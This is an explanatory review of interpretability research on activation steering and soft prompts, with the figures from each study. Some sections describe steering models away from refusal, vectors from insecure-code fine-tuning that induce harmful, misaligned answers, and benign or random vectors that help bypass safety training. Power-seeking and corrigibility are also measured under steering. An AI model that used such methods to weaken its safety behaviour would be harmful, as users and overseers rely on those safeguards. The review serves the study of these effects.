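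Normalisation can also weaken a vector at particular layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a separate vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its answers to maths problems. The model averaged 35.5% on six tests with the vector at layer 22 and 38.2% with it at layer 25, but only about 21% with it at layer 23 or 24. Most of the loss disappeared when they moved the layer-24 vector to just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 and trained it there.

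### Tracing refusal through three models

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effects of a steering vector through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They measured refusal, meaning whether a chat model declines a request. They computed a difference-in-means vector for refusal, applied it to every token at one layer of each model, and tested steering both towards and away from refusal.

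Their method, activation patching, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, MLPs and output matrix. Each node's input is the sum of what earlier nodes added to the residual stream, and each term in that sum is an edge. To test an edge, a researcher runs the model without steering, replaces that one term with its value from a steered run, and measures how far the prediction moves towards the steered one. The measure, $m$, is the logit of the steered model's most likely token minus the logit of the unsteered model's most likely token.

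Counting only edges from the steering layer onwards, Gemma has 8,790, Llama 124,441 and Qwen 195,865. Testing each one separately would take too long, so Cheng and colleagues estimated the effect of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ with gradients:

$$\mathrm{effect}(u,v) \approx (u_{\text{steered}}-u_{\text{base}})^\top\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\, m\!\left(H_{\text{base}}+\tfrac{i}{T}\,\alpha S\right)}{\partial v}.$$

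The first factor is the change that steering causes in the output of $u$. The second is the sensitivity of $m$ to the input of $v$, averaged over $T=10$ steps from no steering to full steering. $H_{\text{base}}$ holds the unsteered activations, and $S$ repeats the steering vector for every token.

Earlier circuit studies mostly examined tasks with a one-token answer, such as simple arithmetic. A refusal runs over many tokens, and once the steered and unsteered answers differ, their later tokens no longer correspond. Cheng and colleagues therefore took a complete steered answer and compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each position in it. They skipped positions where both models preferred the same token and averaged the effects over the rest. They also repeated the comparison on the unsteered answer, measuring how far the predictions moved away from it.

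The highest-scoring edges that connect the steering layer to the output form a circuit. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers steered the model but held every edge outside $C$ at its unsteered value. They then computed the share of the effect that remained:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole graph and $\varnothing$ the model with no steered edges. Recovering 85% of the effect took about 10% of the edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. The edges outside the circuit recovered almost nothing by themselves. These figures describe preferences between pairs of tokens in a fixed text, so they don't show that a model restricted to the circuit would write a complete refusal.

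The strongest edges, roughly the top tenth of each circuit, led to these destinations:

| Destination | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 50.0% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Attention values | 16.0% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| Output matrix | 34.0% | 7.8% | 14.2% |
| Queries and keys | 0.0% | 7.5% | 5.8% |

Edges into queries and keys make up between 69% and 81% of all the edges the researchers considered. Many weaker ones belong to the circuits, where they account for about 44% of the edges in Llama and Qwen and 10% in Gemma.

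### Blocking one route at a time

Edge scores are estimates, so Cheng and colleagues also blocked whole routes while the models wrote complete answers. To freeze the attention pattern, they ran the model without steering at each step, stored the attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run. They froze the value path in the same way. To remove the direct effect on the MLPs, they subtracted the steering vector from each MLP's input but left it in the residual stream for everything else.

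The table gives the loss in percentage points, averaged over the two directions of steering.

| Blocked route | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | 4.5 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Value path | 65.5 | 78.0 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 26.0 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 45.2 |

The paper reports that freezing the attention pattern lowered performance by 8.83% on average. Steering had moved the refusal rate by 79 to 99 points, so freezing the pattern removed about 10% of the effect. Freezing the value path removed about 72% of it.

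The losses add up to more than 100 because blocking one route also weakens the others. An MLP receives what steered heads have added, and later heads receive what that MLP adds.

The small loss from freezing the attention pattern shows that the vector can have most of its effect without directly changing attention. The experiment doesn't rule out that attention helps to continue a refusal once it has started. At each step, the unsteered run that supplied the stored attention weights received the same partial answer as the steered run, so if steering had already produced the words "I cannot", the weights reflected those words.

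### Steering value vectors

The value path matters most in these tests, and its direct part has a simple form. Write $A_j$ for the weight that a head gives to position $j$ and $r_j$ for the root mean square of the steered activation there. With normalisation included, the head's output is

$$\sum_j A_j\, W_O W_V\,\frac{\gamma\odot h_j}{r_j} \;+\; \Big(\alpha\sum_j \frac{A_j}{r_j}\Big)\, W_O W_V(\gamma\odot s).$$

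Cheng and colleagues call the last factor, $W_O W_V(\gamma\odot s)$, the head's steering value vector. It depends only on the steering vector and the model's weights. The text affects only the number in brackets, which is positive whenever $\alpha$ is positive. A head therefore pushes the stream in the same direction at every token and in every conversation, with varying strength. Gemma 2 normalises again after attention, which multiplies the steering value vector by a second set of fixed gains.

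To test how much these vectors matter, the researchers subtracted the normalised steering vector from the input to every head's value calculation. This lowered the steering score by 47 points on average, nearly three quarters of the loss from freezing the whole value path. The rest of that loss comes from heads that receive changes made by earlier steered components.

Steering value vectors can be readable when the original steering vector isn't. The logit lens multiplies a vector by the output matrix and lists the words that score highest. But a vector added at a middle layer still has to pass through later components, so its own highest-scoring words may be irrelevant. Suppose the output vectors for "sorry" and "http" are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The logit lens then gives "http" for the steering vector $(0,1)$. A head whose matrices swap the two entries turns it into the steering value vector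 $(1,0)$, for which the logit lens gives "sorry".

The researchers found a similar pattern in a vector they trained on Gemma's refusals. The vector's own top words included "disambiguazione", "httphttps" and "Lähteet", which have nothing to do with refusing. Its steering value vector at one head of layer 16 gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and at a head of layer 23 it gave "wouldn", "don" and "isn", the beginnings of negative contractions. Llama's difference-in-means vector was also unreadable until the researchers passed it through the heads.

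The evidence that these vectors can be read as words is weaker than the evidence that they matter. The researchers picked the displayed words by hand from each head's top 20, though they also print the full lists. For some heads, they reversed the vector's sign before reading it. One head in layer 17 of Gemma works against the steering. Its steering value vector gave incoherent words, but the reversed vector gave words about harm. The researchers conclude that this head removes those concepts during steering. That is plausible, but reading a vector in both directions also gives them two chances to find words that fit.

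### Different vectors, similar circuits

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared the difference in means with two vectors trained by gradient descent at the same layer. They trained one on target text alone and the other on pairs of responses, using a version of RePS. The three vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet for any two vectors' circuits, about 90% or more of the edges in the smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one.

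The circuits were also largely interchangeable. When the researchers steered with one vector but allowed it to act only through the circuit found for another, most of the effect remained. A random circuit of twice the size recovered less than 10% of it.

Cheng and colleagues also found that much of each vector was unnecessary. They set 84% of the entries in Gemma's difference-in-means vector to zero, using gradients to choose which ones. The steered model still complied with only 0.5% of harmless requests, compared with none under the full vector. When they set the same number of entries to zero at random, it complied with 87.5%. The remaining entries in the three vectors overlapped more than chance would predict, which may partly explain why such different vectors can have the same effect.

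However, the three methods weren't fully independent. Some of the text used to train the two learned vectors came from models steered with the difference in means, so training partly fitted those vectors to reproduce its results. All three were also applied at the same layer, so their effects passed through the same later components. The overlap would be more surprising if the vectors had been trained on unrelated data or added at different layers.

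The study covers only one behaviour, refusal, and one layer per model. Cheng and colleagues say that some of the findings may be unique to refusal. The study also does not examine what happens inside the MLPs, although they receive half or more of the strongest edges.

### Reasoning vectors in Qwen and Llama

Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics, keeping the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It frozen. This method generates answers, checks them against the known solution and adjusts the vector to make correct answers more likely. With a trained vector at every layer, Qwen's average score on the six tests rose from 14.3% to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% it reached with full fine-tuning. Llama's average rose from 11.7% to 25.8%, compared with 26.4% with fine-tuning.

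A single vector at the last layer can act only through the output matrix. In Qwen it closed about half the gap to full fine-tuning, mainly by raising the probability of one word, "To", at the start of the answer. To check this, Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt without steering the model, and accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the vector helped much less. When Llama always chose its most probable token, adding "Step" worked better than the vector, probably because the vector kept acting after the first word.

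A vector added one layer earlier passes through only one more block, and the researchers could choose which parts of that block received it. In Qwen, adding the vector after the whole block reduced its effect to roughly that of the last-layer vector. Adding it after attention but before the MLP kept over half of its gain. Also supplying it to the values of one particular attention head recovered the rest, while supplying it to the queries or keys of any single head made little difference.

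In Llama, adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head or projection accounted for the rest, so several heads seem to contribute together. But in both models, a new vector trained at the point between attention and the MLP did as well as the original. Attention may therefore carry part of a given vector's effect without being necessary for a vector to work.

The shift caused by an early vector changes direction as it passes through later layers. In Qwen, by the time the shift from an early layer reached a much later one, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained at that later layer. The shifts then became more alike again. At the end of the network, the average shifts produced by vectors at any two layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, so vectors at many depths pushed the output in much the same direction. Their similarity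 to the shift from the last-layer vector, which could act only on the output directly, was about 0.21.

### Whether steering recreates the model's own state

A steering vector might work by putting the model into the state it would be in if the text had called for the behaviour. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this idea with function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They tested a Qwen model on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and a Llama model on translating from English to Spanish.

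One experiment gave Qwen and Llama examples with the answers shuffled, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. At every layer from the steering layer onwards, the experimenters then replaced the last token's activation with the one from a correct prompt. This restored the right answers, and its effect served as the reference. Replacing the activation at the steering layer alone gave less than 2% of that effect, and a steering vector no larger than the natural difference between the two prompts' activations did little better. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as this difference in Qwen, where they produced 54% of the reference effect, and 26 times as large in Llama, where they produced 82%.

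These vectors don't reproduce the model's usual activation at that layer. The ratios may exaggerate the contrast, though, because the steering layers were early, where the model may not yet have computed much of what the task requires. Shih and colleagues also chose settings that produced strong steering, and tested only one task per model.

They contrast this with a change that the model does use in its computation. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the activation at one written state so that it encoded a different state, without changing the visible text. Qwen's next step followed the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random changes of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. In the first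 version, cutting one attention connection from the altered token removed 94% of the effect.

A function vector for the same task produced the altered next state in 64% of held-out cases. But only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that encode the state, so it produced similar answers mostly through a different change. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model converted this change into a state in later layers.

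### Which findings are likely to generalise

The arithmetic of normalisation applies to any transformer that rescales activations before each block. Aparin and Gaintseva's finding about direction also held in all seven models they tested, though they steered each model only at a point three quarters of the way through its layers.

Evidence that the attention pattern plays only a small role comes from two behaviours, refusal and mathematical reasoning. The evidence on reasoning is narrower because Sinii and colleagues could trace the routes only through the final block. Most steering takes place in the middle layers, which they describe as harder to analyse. Both studies also steered every position they tested, which makes changes to the keys largely cancel. Activation addition steers only the first few positions. Their influence on later tokens depends on how much attention they receive,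 so the attention pattern probably matters more for this method.

Many ordinary tasks depend on where the model attends. Given "After Mary and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a bottle to", a model has to find the name that appears only once. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) divided each head's contribution to this task among queries, keys and values. Queries contributed most in the heads that copy the name, and keys contributed most in heads that direct attention away from the repeated one. Adding a constant vector may be enough for behaviours that can apply to a whole answer, such as refusing or reasoning step by step. But a behaviour that depends on finding the right item in the context may require changing where the model attends. Some methods steer the queries to do this, and *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) examines the damage that can result when they reroute attention.

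The components that a steering vector works through differ between models. Removing the direct effect on the MLPs lowered the score by 26 points in Gemma and 63 in Llama, and attention's contribution to the effect of the reasoning vectors came from one head in Qwen but several in Llama. Closely related models share more. When Sinii and colleagues moved a full set of reasoning vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to the instruction-tuned version, the vectors produced 94% of the gain that the instruction-tuned model got from its own. In the 7-billion-parameter family, however, vectors from the mathematics model made the instruction-tuned model slightly worse.

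## When does steering fail, and what else does it change?

On some inputs, a steering vector can have no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. It can also damage the model's general ability or change behaviour that the operator didn't mean to change. Some of these problems may come from the vector's length rather than its direction. Adding a random vector of the same length would show which, but the main experiments below mostly use no steering or other methods as the baseline.

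### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined how steering affected each input, because an average effect can hide large differences between inputs. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, using two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. One dataset tests for short-sightedness by offering a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week.

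Let $y^+$ be the answer that shows the behaviour, here taking the 10 dollars, and $y^-$ the other answer. For a question $x$, the measure of steering is

$$m(x) = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-), \qquad \Delta m(x) = m_{\text{steered}}(x) - m_{\text{unsteered}}(x).$$

An input is anti-steerable if $\Delta m$ is negative, meaning steering made the behaviour less likely relative to the alternative. The model's answer may stay the same, so the share of anti-steerable inputs is not the share of reversed answers.

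Tan and colleagues found that in many datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. They trace part of the problem to the answer format, which labels the options A and B. A vector can encode the label along with the behaviour. In one dataset steering worked better when the wanted answer was B, and in another when it was A. If a vector encoded only "answer A", and A was the wanted answer half the time, it would push the model the wrong way on half of the inputs. A random vector would tend to do the same, because its direction is unrelated to the behaviour.

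Behaviours that were easy or hard to steer in one model tended to be so in the other, which suggests that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. The vectors had less effect when the test prompts contained instructions absent from the training data. They generalised best to prompts where the model already showed the behaviour without steering.

Braun studied the same problem in Llama 2-7B-Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each of 36 datasets. About a third of all test inputs were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. More training data would probably not have helped, because for most datasets a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500.

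### What predicts success

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that would explain why some behaviours are easier to steer. One is directional agreement. Each training pair $i$ gives an activation difference $\Delta_i$, and the steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is their average cosine similarity with $s$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta_i^\top s}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}.$$

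Suppose two pairs give the differences $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Their average is $(3,0)$, and the agreement is 0.95. The differences $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ are just as long, but they largely cancel, so their average is $(1,0)$ and the agreement is 0.32.

Braun found this kind of cancellation in real data. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. If the differences within a dataset all had the same length, these ratios would correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 in the easiest datasets and below 0.25 in the hardest. Even in the easiest datasets, a typical difference would then point about 60 degrees away from the vector.

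The other property is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. After projecting every activation onto that direction, Braun computes the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the projected positive and negative activations, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the means are 1 and $-1$ and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the two groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1. With bell-shaped distributions, a random positive activation would then lie above a random negative one only 76% of the time.

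Across the 36 datasets, both properties had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering and the share of anti-steerable inputs. They also correlated with an overall steerability ranking, based on how fast the average $m$ rises with the steering coefficient. An operator can compute both properties before steering, which makes them useful warnings. But each gives one number for a whole dataset, so neither can identify which inputs are anti-steerable.

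Part of the correlation with effect size may come from the length of the steering vector. When the differences disagree, the vector is shorter, so a coefficient of 1 changes the activations less. That could explain a weak effect but not a reversed one. Scaling the vectors to the same length would show how much of the correlation is due to length. Braun's baseline is the unsteered model; a comparison with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the remaining effect depends on direction.

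Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well, but calls the evidence correlational. The comparison of seven types of training prompt complicates this explanation. Adding instructions or worked examples made the activation differences agree much more closely in direction, but the resulting vectors did not steer more reliably. This is likely because similar instructions add the same difference to every pair of prompts, which raises agreement without adding information about the behaviour. Directional agreement may therefore be informative only when the datasets use the same prompt format.

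Braun also trained linear classifiers to separate the positive and negative activations. The groups hardly overlapped along the directions the classifiers found, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly in some other direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that trained the classifiers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, including random ones.

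All these results come from one model answering two-choice questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the workshop paper that preceded the thesis, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) expect the results to hold for other methods that add a constant vector. They are less sure about methods that also multiply the activation by a matrix and so can move different activations in different directions.

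### Control against text quality

In longer texts, we can see what else changes as the coefficient rises. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, using thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each property they wanted to control, they computed a difference in means from 100 contrasting pairs of texts, then tried coefficients from $-5$ to 5.

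The vectors controlled topic, sentiment and reading difficulty, but coefficients above 2 or below -2 made the summaries much worse. The models first invented facts that matched the steering. For example, when steered towards positive sentiment, they added happy events that weren't in the article. With stronger steering, they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models tolerated stronger steering before their summaries degraded.

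Toxicity was the hardest property to induce. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the vector had little effect on toxicity at coefficients below 2, but quality dropped substantially above 1. The researchers attribute this resistance to the model's safety training. At high coefficients, the model often repeated toxic words instead of writing a summary.

For comparison, the researchers wrote prompts that asked for each property. The table gives average scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles. A lower reading difficulty score means simpler language.

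| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering with a coefficient of 1 was about as effective as prompting. Raising the coefficient to 2 made steering much stronger for topic and sentiment but risked lowering the quality of the text, which prompting hardly affected. Prompting also improved more with model size, and the two methods gave similar control in the larger models.

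Combining steering with a matching prompt allowed smaller coefficients. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by 0.5, while the combination needed a coefficient of only 0.5. The combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths, but it made the damage to quality worse at high strengths.

Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off for any token whose activation was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This conditional steering reduced the damage but weakened control.

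The experiments compare steering to prompting and to the unsteered model, so they don't show how much of the damage would also occur with a random vector of the same length. The toxicity vector did more harm than the sentiment vector at equal coefficients, but the researchers didn't scale the vectors to a common length, so the difference may be due to length rather than direction.

### How changed queries pull attention away from the task

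A steered model can write fluent text but give wrong answers if it no longer retrieves the information it needs. *Don't Lose Focus* examines this problem in query-space steering, which adds a vector $r$ to the queries of attention heads rather than to the residual stream. This moves attention towards positions whose keys point along $r$, whether or not they are relevant to the task.

On ordinary tasks, each attention head concentrates on a few tokens. The researchers define its focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of its attention, and call the rest tail tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. Steering often moved attention from focus tokens to tail tokens, and stronger steering moved more of it. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking claimed that the price was missing from a maths problem about a pizza, although the problem stated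 it.

Query-space steering works only by changing attention, so preventing every change in attention would make it useless. When the researchers removed the parts of $r$ that lie along the main directions in which keys vary, most of the steering effect disappeared once those directions covered just 20% of the variation.

Their method, steering via key-orthogonal projections (SKOP), removes less. It first records the differences between the keys of focus tokens $a$ and tail tokens $b$ on a sample of ordinary tasks, and computes

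$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(k_a-k_b)(k_a-k_b)^\top\big].$$

The leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the directions in which focus and tail keys differ most. SKOP takes enough of them to cover 90% of the total, puts them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and replaces $r$ with $r - UU^\top r$. It does this only in the 20% of heads where $r$ would disturb attention most.

The projection largely preserves the focus tokens' combined share of attention, but steering can still shift attention between them. Suppose that a head has two focus tokens with keys $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ and one tail token with key $(0,0)$. Without steering, the query is $(1,0)$. Ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores are 3, 3 and 0, and the focus tokens together receive 98% of the attention. Adding the steering vector $r = (-1,1)$ to the query changes the scores to 1, $-1$ and 0, and the focus tokens' share falls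 to 76%. The focus and tail keys differ mainly in their first entry, so SKOP sets that entry of $r$ to zero, leaving $(0,1)$. The scores become 4, 2 and 0. The focus tokens keep 98% of the attention, but the first one's share rises from 49% to 87%, which can still affect the output.

The researchers tested SKOP on Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, the scores for power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) are a language model's ratings from 1 to 4, and the other scores are percentages.

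| Test | Unsteered | Residual-stream vector | Query-space vector | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.49 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 2.79 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 46.1 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions | 26.2 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense | 70.5 | 27.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
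| School maths | 75.2 | 14.0 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all the steering effect of the ordinary query-space vector and most of the model's ability. The losses from the other vectors are close to a worst case, because the researchers applied the vectors at every layer and chose the strength that steered best, without regard to other abilities.

In another test, the model had to find a fact in a long text while a vector made it put its answer in quotation marks. With 16,000 tokens of context, it found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with the query-space vector and 88.2% with SKOP. The query-space vector also lost much of its effect in long texts. The share of answers in quotation marks fell from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000, while under SKOP it fell from 84.6% to 71.6%.

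The main comparisons use vectors made from contrasting examples, so they don't show whether a random query vector of equal length would divert as much attention. Splitting the vectors in the most affected heads gave more direct evidence that direction matters. The part that SKOP keeps produced most of the steering, and the part it removes caused most of the loss in ability. The researchers suspect the remaining effect comes from shifts among the focus tokens, but they haven't ruled out other causes.

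These results are consistent with the experiment in which steering towards or away from refusal kept about 90% of its effect under a frozen attention pattern. That experiment steered the residual stream, so the vector could still act through values and MLPs. A query-space vector acts only through the attention pattern, so freezing the pattern would remove its effect completely.

The two studies also concern different outcomes. A model must find particular numbers in the prompt to solve a maths problem, but not to refuse a request. A residual-stream vector shifts the queries, which could therefore interfere with the maths while contributing little to the refusal. If so, freezing the attention pattern of a steered model should restore its maths score without weakening the intended behaviour. The refusal experiment did not measure maths, and *Don't Lose Focus* leaves residual-stream steering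 to future work, so the large losses in the residual-stream column could come from attention, the other routes, or both.

### Steering only the prompt

Another way to limit the damage is to steer fewer tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao and colleagues use prompt-only steering, which adds the vector to some of the prompt's tokens but not to the generated ones. Stored keys and values carry its effect into the answer. The vector doesn't directly change the queries of generated tokens, and repeated additions can't accumulate as the answer grows. Braun and colleagues suggest that such accumulation contributes to the damage in summaries.

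Bao and colleagues' vectors and LoReFT act only on prompt tokens, and both did well on *AxBench*, which is some evidence that steering the prompt is enough. But both methods are also trained differently from ordinary steering vectors, so the choice of tokens may not explain their scores. The benchmark also doesn't test maths or retrieval from long texts.

Prompt-only steering depends on later tokens attending to the steered ones, so its effect may fade in long conversations. To isolate the benefit of steering only the prompt, a study could add the same random vector to the prompt alone in one run and to every token in another, then compare how much ability the model loses.

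### Unintended changes in other behaviour

Some side effects are predictable. In the summarisation study, steering a Qwen model towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic. The vectors had little effect on the other properties measured.

Safety behaviour may be more fragile. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xiong and colleagues in which vectors with harmless purposes, such as making a model answer in a fixed data format, made attempts to bypass the model's safety training more successful.

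In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues asked whether a steering vector could reproduce this effect without changing the model's weights.

They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same requests, without the answers. At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the tokens of each request and then over all $N$ requests:

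$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{\ell,t}(x_i)-h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,t}(x_i)\big),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in request $x_i$. They added these vectors to the original model at two to four layers with a coefficient of 3, steering the prompt and the first three tokens of the answer.

The tests were two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and HEx-PHI (300). The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged both harmful and coherent.

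| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
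| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

In the largest Qwen3.5 model, steering produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of request. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rates of harmful answers.

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from. Their comparison favours that conclusion, though, because a coefficient of 3 triples the average shift that fine-tuning caused at each chosen layer. Some differences between steered and fine-tuned scores are also smaller than the variation between experiments. Steered Qwen3.5-27B scored 23.3% on StrongREJECT in the main comparison and 33.6% in a comparison of layers, although both list the same layers and coefficient. The gap between its steered and fine-tuned scores on that test is only 3.5 points.

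The measure also covers only one kind of misalignment, harmful answers to harmful requests, so a vector that only weakened refusal would score highly. Cao and colleagues note that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct harmful requests while behaving badly in open-ended conversation. The results show a broad loss of refusal, which is serious, but they don't establish the wider change that Betley and colleagues described.

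A separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, with vectors at the first 16 layers, shows why harmfulness has to be measured together with coherence. The rate of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a coefficient of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. Only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent at 5, so the drop does not mean the model had become safer.

As a control, Cao and colleagues made a vector in the same way from secure code. It produced no harmful answers on either test, and nearly all the answers were coherent. They infer that the effect depends on how the vector is made, but they did not rescale the secure-code vector to the length of the insecure-code one, so it may simply have changed the model's activations less. The vector also failed to reproduce the behaviour of its source, the model fine-tuned on secure code, which gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT prompts.

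In another test, Cao and colleagues did keep the length fixed. They projected the insecure-code vectors onto a few dimensions, then rescaled them to their original length. The rate on StrongREJECT was zero with one dimension and 13.4% with ten, so whether a vector of that length raises the rate depends on its direction.

Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random vectors can weaken refusal and increase compliance with harmful requests. The main experiments don't include random vectors of equal length at the same layers, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from something the model learned from insecure code and how much comes from a large change to its activations weakening refusal.

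## How is a soft prompt trained, and how does it act on the model?

Researchers train a soft prompt by gradient descent, adjusting a few input vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. The trained prompt acts through attention. Later tokens give it some of the attention weight they would otherwise give to the text, which mixes its value vectors with the text's. In a single attention layer, this mixing is a weighted average, which strictly limits what the prompt can change. The limit is looser across several layers, and 256 vectors can reproduce most of what reinforcement learning adds to some models.

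### Training the vectors

To train a soft prompt, an operator needs example inputs $x$ with the desired answers $y$. The operator chooses a number of vectors, $L$, and fills a matrix $P$ with $L$ rows of the same width as the model's embeddings. These rows go into the input alongside the embedded text. The model then assigns a probability to each token of the desired answer, and training looks for the $P$ that minimises

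$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid P, x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, use this form, in which dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ gives long and short answers equal weight.

Backpropagation works backwards through every layer to find how the loss changes with each number in the input. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights, but prompt tuning changes only $P$. Suppose raising one entry of $P$ by 0.01 would lower the loss by 0.002. The gradient for that entry is then $-0.2$, and plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.3 raises the entry by 0.06. The program updates every entry this way, over many batches of examples.

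A trained soft prompt is small. In an 8-billion-parameter model of width 4,096, a soft prompt of twenty vectors contains $20 \times 4{,}096 = 81{,}920$ numbers, about 0.001% of the model's parameter count. At 16 bits each, they take up 160 kilobytes. Each training step still runs the whole model forwards and backwards.

Lester and colleagues tested the main design choices on T5 models, using eight language-understanding tasks. They normally trained 100 vectors for 30,000 steps. Most model sizes needed more than one vector, but going beyond 20 brought only small gains. Starting from random numbers worked worse than starting from the embeddings of common words, and starting from the embeddings of the task's answer labels worked best. The number of vectors and their starting values mattered less in larger models. In the 11-billion-parameter model, a single vector performed well, the starting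 values made no difference, and prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning.

### Prefixes and trained caches

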